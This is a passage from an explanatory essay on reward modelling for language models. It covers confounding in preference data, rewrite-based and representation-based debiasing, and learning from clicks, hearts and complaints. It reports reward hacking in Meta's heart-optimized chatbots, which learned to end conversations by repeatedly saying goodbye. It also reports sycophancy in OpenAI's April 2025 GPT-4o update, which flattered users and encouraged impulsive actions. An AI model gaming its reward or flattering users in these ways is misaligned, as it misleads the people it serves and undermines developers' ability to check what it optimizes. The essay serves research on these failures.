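A developer who tested only on familiar pairs would hardly notice the problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the 0.6 row is close to what an ordinary dataset would give. Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation in training, probably because the two advantages partly cancel and leave a small difference in reward. The two accuracies differ by about 5 points in the first row, so the correlation accounts for only about 5 of the 10 points in the last row.

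When one response is better on both qualities, any positive weights predict the label correctly, so the pair provides little information about the right weights. Only conflicting pairs, where each response is better on one quality, show which quality matters more. If the differences between responses on the two qualities follow bell curves, conflicting pairs make up half of the data when the differences are uncorrelated but only 14% at a correlation of 0.9, or about 2,200 of the 15,000 comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this is a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification. With unlimited data, even 14% would be enough to find the right weights.

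The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Labellers judging helpfulness had mostly asked for assistance, while those judging harmlessness had tried to provoke harmful answers. Other researchers later added artificial labels that show how each pair would be judged under the other goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's goal, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (complete confounding).

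They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons, and all three received the labeller's goal as an input. The basic model simply combined the goal with the text. The two-headed model learned one set of features from the text and had a separate scoring formula for each goal. The adversarial model added a penalty for features that revealed the goal, to discourage it from relying on the type of prompt. The table gives their accuracy when the prompt type and the goal did not match:

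| Prompt type matches goal in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model did best as long as the training data contained some mismatched cases. When it contained none (the 100% setting), all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%, and the adversarial model did worst. It still scored 68.4% on matched cases. The training data in this setting included no judgments of how harmless an answer to an ordinary request was, so more data of the same kind would not have supplied them. Outside the experiment, a developer would usually face a harder task, because preference logs rarely record what each labeller was trying to judge.

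Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend changing how developers collect data, such as by asking people to explain their choices or showing them pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. They also note that combining data from several environments may identify the rewards under weaker assumptions.

### Rewriting responses to break the correlation

Several recent methods try to produce such pairs from an existing log by having a language model rewrite the responses. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call their version Crome. It works as follows:

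1. For each prompt, a language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse, trying to change nothing else. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
3. Other pairs of answers are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties, since neither answer is any use. This teaches the reward model to ignore differences in style and length without anyone having to list them.
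4. The reward model trains on the original comparisons and on those new ones that an ordinary reward model finds difficult.

On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer, Crome raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. On pairs where the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 83.1%. On the newer RewardBench 2, overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.6%, but accuracy on maths and on following precise instructions fell by about two points each.

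Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) focus on length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was longer and had a language model write versions with the same meaning but a different length, and versions with the same length but different content. They then checked whether a reference reward model changed its ranking when only the length changed. For 47% of the pairs, the ranking changed in most of the tests. They trained new reward models on the rankings the reference model gave those pairs once the lengths were equal, and on examples in which the original response beat a worse one of the same length.

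The original reward model matched people's choices in 24.9% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons where they had preferred the much shorter response. Retraining raised this to 49.3%, removing a strong bias towards length, but the model still did no better than guessing. Its average on the first RewardBench was also close to chance, at 50.6%.

Language models trained with the new scores nevertheless improved. In AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses, the win rate after adjusting for length rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and responses became 45% shorter. An earlier method called ODIN produced even shorter responses but won only 12.2%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. The cause is unclear, given how poorly the reward model ranked ordinary pairs.

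*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a simpler kind of rewrite. It adds an unwanted feature, such as jargon or vagueness, to the response people rejected, and trains the reward model to still prefer the one they chose. This reduced all five biases it targeted.

### Separating features inside the reward model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that splits the reward model's internal description of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the score only from the causal part. It doesn't rewrite any text. One penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, a second discourages the non-causal part from containing anything that predicts people's choices, and a third makes sure that the two parts together still describe the response.

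CausalRM raised accuracy from 59.7% to 62.3% on kinds of dialogue data absent from the training set, and from 83.0% to 85.6% on unfamiliar maths data. The researchers also planted a false clue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%.

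This is a good result, but the labels alone cannot establish that the phrase was irrelevant. People who liked the phrase could have produced the same training data, and CausalRM would then have learned the same scores. The method makes no intervention that could distinguish the two cases. Its success probably comes from the limit on information, which favours some patterns over others. That limit may correctly remove a stock phrase but also wrongly remove a real cause that is equally easy to leave out.

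### Is a language model's rewrite a clean intervention?

A rewrite can separate the effects of two features only if it changes one and leaves the other alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that language models often change more than they were asked to. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that they began with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. The reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest, if the typo fixes were ignored, that the model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

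They correct for this by rewriting the response twice. When GPT-4o changed the same review back to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an effect of zero, which is the correct result. In the full experiment, the effect estimated from the double rewrite stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from the single rewrite and from a simple comparison of averages became increasingly wrong.

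Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite works under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature under study. Both assumptions are plausible for typos and opening letters but more doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer or drop caveats when it shortens one.

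When they applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than simple comparisons suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of those comparisons, since longer answers can also be better. Studies that measure bias by correlation have the same problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468, but we can't tell from those figures how much of either correlation was bias. Some length bias is real, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models' scores for answers with and without extra wording and found significant length biases in all of the models, some toward longer answers and some toward shorter ones. Some models whose developers had curated the data against wordiness scored short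 wrong answers above correct ones.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites are approximate and may change style or length along with the intended quality. An earlier version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proves that the method can recover the true reward, but the proof assumes that rewriting an answer to change a real quality never alters a superficial one. In practice, making an answer clearer often changes its length. Pairing answers with unrelated questions is meant to correct for this, but this relies on the assumption that a feature with no value in an irrelevant answer also has none in a relevant one. Extra detail, for example, may be valuable only when the answer addresses the question.

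Even if a rewrite is perfect, someone still has to observe how people respond to it to complete the experiment. Crome bases each label on what the language model was told to change, and Kim and colleagues take many of their labels from a reward model. Neither method asks people to judge the new pairs, so the rewrites add the language model's assumptions about what people value. Those assumptions may be good, but they are not new evidence. Showing people the rewritten pairs in random order would provide that evidence.

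### Features that people really do prefer

Such an experiment might show that people like some of the features these methods remove. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which human judges often chose longer responses even when the content was the same. Length was a cause of those judges' labels, so a reward model that had learned exactly why people prefer a response would reward length. A developer who removes this preference must believe that the extra words don't benefit the user. The same applies to flattery and agreement, which human judges systematically reward, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

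Removing a feature can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Bu and colleagues on two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered the models' overall agreement with people and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. The paper also warns that suppressing one bias can redirect optimization towards other biases.

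Maths problems make it possible to check the benefit directly, because they have correct answers. Yang and colleagues used several reward models to train a language model that initially solved 80.0% of problems from unfamiliar datasets:

| Reward model | Accuracy in ranking pairs of solutions | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information | 82.5% | 49.9% |
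| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

InfoRM ranked solutions almost as accurately as the standard reward model, but optimizing InfoRM's score destroyed much of the language model's ability. A developer who looked only at how well each reward model predicted preferences would have had no reason to expect this.

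## Reward models trained on clicks, copies and reactions

Chatbot companies' logs of ordinary use record whether someone copied a response, reacted to it or complained in the next message. Developers can train a reward model on these signals without paying people to compare responses, and then optimize a language model against the reward model's score.

The main difference from commissioned comparisons is that users don't have to respond, whereas a paid labeller makes a choice for every pair. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a "Love" reaction (a heart) on only about one message in a thousand. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and used a language model to classify the user's next message. About 17% of these messages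 were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no opinion.

The people who do respond aren't typical. Heart reactions at Meta cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add one when they say goodbye. Users also write their own prompts, so their preferences can be confounded with their topics, as with the medical experts who like jargon.

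The absence of a click, copy or reaction is also ambiguous, because someone who reads a useful answer and closes the app leaves the same record as someone who gives up in frustration.

Ordinary logs also lack paired responses, because each user usually sees only one, but this seems to matter less. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one response from each pair and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons.

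### How ImplicitRM interprets silence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning satisfaction from signals such as copying. They assume that a user copies a response only if two things are true: the response satisfied the user, and the user is inclined to act on satisfaction by copying. This gives four groups, of which the log identifies only the first:

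| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to act | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

How likely people are to click, copy or react depends on the kind of conversation. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy a friendly reply, even when they like it. A model that treats every uncopied response as a failure would therefore undervalue friendly replies.

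This could mislead a developer even about responses to the same prompt. Suppose someone asks for advice. A checklist would satisfy 50% of users, and 80% of those would copy it, so its copy rate is 40%. A conversational answer would satisfy 90%, but only 10% of those would copy it, so its copy rate is 9%, and optimizing for copies would favour the checklist.

ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks that read the same text x. One estimates the probability of satisfaction, s(x), and the other the probability of being inclined to act, t(x). Training repeats three steps:

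1. Put every copied response in the positive and active group.
2. Divide each uncopied response among the other three groups in proportion to their current probabilities. For example, its share in the positive and passive group is s(1 − t) / (1 − st).
3. Update the satisfaction network as if these shares were real labels, so that a response with a 40% share in the positive groups counts as 40% satisfied. Update the other network in the same way, using the shares in the active groups.

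These steps are designed to increase the likelihood of the log, which is the probability the model assigns to the copies and non-copies that occurred.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets and measured how well it recovered the true labels. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no improvement on always predicting the average:

| Dataset | Naive model | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
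|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The researchers then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train language models. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the naive scores was given harmful requests from the HarmBench test, a judge model rated 84% of its responses safe. With ImplicitRM's scores, the figure was 93%.

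### One copy rate, many explanations

The log can't determine satisfaction under these assumptions, because it only shows how often people copy:

Pr(copy | x) = s(x) × t(x)

Suppose 1,000 people read similar answers and 300 copy them. That fits 30% satisfaction if every satisfied person copies, and it fits 60% satisfaction if half of them do. Dividing the readers into groups doesn't help, as we can see by running ImplicitRM's steps from three different starting points:

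| Starting estimates | Positive, active | Positive, passive | Negative, active | Negative, passive | New estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 30%, t = 100% | 300 | 0 | 700 | 0 | s = 30%, t = 100% |
| s = 60%, t = 50% | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 | s = 60%, t = 50% |
| s = 100%, t = 30% | 300 | 700 | 0 | 0 | s = 100%, t = 30% |

In each case, the steps return the starting estimates unchanged. If the starting estimates don't multiply to 30%, the steps adjust them until they do, but the result depends on the starting values. Starting from 90% and 50% leads to about 87% and 34.5%, while starting from 50% and 50% leads to about 55% for both.

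Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, a 2026 paper on medical prediction, points out that the two factors always appear as a product, so multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the likelihood unchanged. Swapping the two factors also leaves it unchanged. ImplicitRM's two networks have the same design and the same input, so the likelihood doesn't determine which one represents satisfaction.

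Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they could see everyone's satisfaction. But the theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct. The two networks produce those estimates, and the correct probabilities cannot be identified from the log.

The good test results don't show that the method overcomes this problem, because the copies were simulated. Wang and colleagues started from datasets with known ratings, labeled the better-rated responses satisfying, and generated copies from those labels. Their formula assumes that every satisfied user copies the response. They then hid copies at random to reach a chosen copy rate, so every satisfied user was equally likely to have a copy recorded, whatever the response. The simulation therefore leaves out the difference in copying between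 factual answers and friendly replies that motivated the method.

When all satisfied users are equally likely to copy, copy rates also rank responses correctly. The naive model's estimates are too low, which reduces its R², but it should still tend to pick the right response.

Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that part of the improvement has a different source. They trained a version of ImplicitRM that assumes satisfied users never stay silent. It counts every uncopied response as a failure, so its satisfaction network has exactly the same objective as the naive model. But it scored 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with the naive model's 0.55. The treatment of silence can't explain that gap, though differences in training settings might.

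The safety results also depend on the simulation. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels record how harmful a response is, so the simulated users like safe responses and never copy harmful ones. Real users who ask for something harmful may well copy the answer if they get it.

### Information that would separate the factors

The most direct solution is for the company to ask a random sample of the 1,000 readers whether they were satisfied. If 60% said yes, it could infer that half of satisfied readers copy. Nearly everyone sampled would need to answer, or the survey would have the same problem as the log.

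A company could also look for responses that almost certainly satisfied the user, such as code that then passed the user's own tests. If users copied half of those responses, and satisfied users copy other responses at the same rate, a 30% copy rate implies that 60% of responses satisfied the user. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, lists several assumptions of this kind and explains that some such assumption is necessary even when all satisfied users are equally likely to act.

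If the inclination to copy varies, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) suggests assuming that it depends on only some of the recorded features, such as the type of request. The company would then look within each type for replies that were certain to succeed. The restriction on features isn't enough by itself, because we could halve the estimated satisfaction with all friendly replies and double the estimated inclination to copy them without changing any predicted copy rate.

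Assumptions about the shape of the two functions can help too. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) proves that if both follow logistic curves, the log determines the two curves but not which curve belongs to which function. Someone would still have to decide which one represents satisfaction, perhaps by choosing the one that rises with accuracy. The answer would also depend on both curves being logistic.

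A randomized change to the product can narrow the range. Suppose the company shows a larger copy button to a random half of users, and their copy rate rises from 30% to 45%. If only satisfied people copy, at least 45% of users must be satisfied. The upper limit remains 100%, because some satisfied people may never copy anything.

Finally, the company could record more about what silent users do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used mouse movements and signals from a webcam eye tracker to predict which responses people preferred. Reward models given only the text were correct about 55% of the time. In the paper's own model, the behavioural signals had much more weight than response length, which is often the most important feature in ordinary reward models. Such signals could help distinguish a user who read a response to the end from one who never looked at it,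 but researchers still need stated preferences to interpret them.

All these approaches assume that a user who copies an answer is satisfied with it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may click by mistake. A user might also copy a wrong answer to show a colleague how bad it is.

### Reweighting the people who respond

Upvotes and downvotes avoid part of the problem because they include negative opinions. The developer can treat silent users as missing data instead of guessing what their silence means. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a method for such feedback. It is unrelated to Yang and colleagues' method of the same name.

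Some feedback is wrong, for instance because of a misclick, so CausalRM models how such errors arise and adjusts the training objective to cancel their effect. People are also more likely to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. CausalRM corrects for this with inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the estimated probability that a user gives feedback on a response. If users vote on 20% of jokes and 2% of tax explanations, each vote on a tax explanation counts ten times as much as a vote on a joke. The weighted feedback then represents all the responses people saw, including those they didn't rate.

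This corrects for differences between responses but not for differences between people who saw the same response. Suppose 100 people read an answer, and 80 like it. One in ten of those upvotes it, while half of the 20 who dislike it downvote it:

| Opinion | People | Votes | Chance of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the answer | 80 | 8 up | 10% |
| Dislike the answer | 20 | 10 down | 50% |

Only 44% of the votes are positive, although 80% of readers like the answer. The overall chance of a vote is 18%, so weighting each vote by 1/0.18 leaves the positive share at 44%. Weighting the upvotes by 10 and the downvotes by 2 would give the correct 80%. But to calculate those weights, the developer would have to know how many silent readers liked the answer.

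Users decide whether to vote, so the developer can't record these propensities as the software that showed the banner could. The developer has to estimate them and assume unconfoundedness.

Wang, Pan and colleagues report that their method improved safety scores by 49.2% on the WildGuardMix test and by 32.7% on HarmBench. They evaluated the reward models on the same three labelled datasets used to test ImplicitRM. The ratings in those datasets were commissioned or machine-generated, so good results on them can't show whether the method accounts for real people's reasons for voting.

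Recommendation systems have used such feedback for much longer. Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* that the propensities behind industrial logs are usually unavailable because the systems that chose the items are too complex. In their experiments, a reward model trained on logged feedback predicted ratings no better than each item's average. Optimizing a recommender against that reward model made the recommender's real performance collapse.

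Chidambaram and colleagues propose training directly on the logged choices, weighting each by e^(r/λ), where r is the recorded reward and λ controls how much extra weight high rewards get. With λ = 1, an item the user rated five stars counts about 7.4 times as much as one rated three. The method needs neither propensities nor a reward model, and it outperformed the alternatives on four datasets. They call it immune to reward hacking, but it is immune only to errors in a learned reward model. If the recorded reward is watch time and sensational videos keep people watching, the method will recommend more of them.

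### Learning from complaints in real chats

Peng and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort real users' follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They dropped the messages that remained neutral, which left about 186,000 labelled responses, and trained a reward model called WildReward to predict each response's level.

If a user praised one response and had asked a similar question within the previous two turns, the researchers also relabeled the response to that earlier question as positive. This added about 12,000 positive examples. A check of 20 cases supported the relabeling in 90% of them.

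The other change concerned refusals. Users often complain when a chatbot declines a harmful request, even if declining was right. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints and corrected the labels. With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without them, but its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 97% to 72%. Fewer than one label in 300 therefore largely determined how the reward model treated refusals. The log didn't show that these users were wrong, so the researchers had to decide that themselves.

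The table compares the larger WildReward model, which has 8 billion parameters, with the best score among eight conventional reward models:

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard cases | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward did best on the two tests that favor factual accuracy over impressive style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Reward models were also consistently more accurate when the same number of training examples came from ten times as many users.

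However, some of the labels may not reflect users' opinions at all. When a follow-up message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to label the response positive or negative based on its own judgment of the response's quality. Part of WildReward's accuracy may therefore come from that model's knowledge.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, which generated new responses during training for WildReward to score. Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when trained with a conventional reward model. The largest gains were on two tests of open-ended responses judged by another language model, GPT-4o mini.

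These benchmarks show that complaints and thanks in old chats contain information that carries over to other labelled data. No one tried the new model, so the benchmarks can't show whether users would be happier with it. The reward model also learned only from people who expressed an opinion or to whom gpt-oss-120b attributed one.

### Optimizing for hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues tested their models on users. They trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart, using a million examples from Meta AI's logs. They counted every response without a heart as a negative example and set the share of responses with hearts at 10%.

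They first checked whether the reward model could predict the results of past A/B tests. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared the average score the reward model gave it on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. None of those versions had been optimized for hearts, so this was an easier test than predicting the effect of optimizing for them.

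Next they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but different weights on predicted hearts. An A/B test then compared them on at least a million prompts each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in predicted hearts | | +18% | +33% |
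| Change in actual hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A reward model trained only on old logs thus raised the metric it predicted. The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37%, assuming prompts are independent. The true interval is probably wider, since one person can send many prompts.

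This success is consistent with the identification problem. To predict hearts, a reward model needs only the product of satisfaction and the inclination to react, which the log determines. But a developer who wants to raise satisfaction can't tell from the product alone which factor changed. Hearts could rise by 28% because 28% more people were satisfied, or because the same number were satisfied and each became 28% more likely to react.

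Changes in the model's behaviour make the second explanation plausible for at least part of the increase. People often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The optimized models began to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes answered unclear messages by repeatedly saying goodbye. Han and colleagues describe this as reward hacking.

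The tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may have valued the warmer tone, so part of the increase may reflect a real benefit. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score came from another reward model, trained on expert comparisons, so it is also a proxy.

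Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for several measures of early use, such as the number of prompts sent on the first day, but keenness may still explain the correlation, as with reminders and renewals. They say they use hearts as a practical proxy and don't claim to optimize true satisfaction. They don't report whether users of the optimized versions returned more often, which the same A/B test could have measured if it had run long enough.

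### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had passed offline evaluations and an A/B test. The company finished the release on 25 April and started withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

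The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

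OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the new signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases memory made the problem worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of skills and behaviour | Generally good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
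| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. The company released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

With random assignment, the A/B test may have accurately measured how much the update raised users' ratings, but it couldn't establish whether agreeing with someone's angry or impulsive plan was good for that person. Both the reward signal and the test relied on users' immediate reactions. If flattery makes those reactions more positive, optimizing for them produces more flattery, which then appears as an improvement in the test.

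An A/B test shows how a change affects the metrics it measures, for the people and period it covers. It gives no direct evidence about anything else, however many users take part. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer test might have revealed some of the harm, as one did when Facebook relaxed its controls on clickbait. But a longer test of the same ratings would still miss harm that users don't notice or don't blame on the chatbot.

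After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgements, even when A/B results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. The new tests measure a known failure directly, but for failures nobody has thought to measure, the company still depends on people noticing that something is wrong, as some of its testers had.
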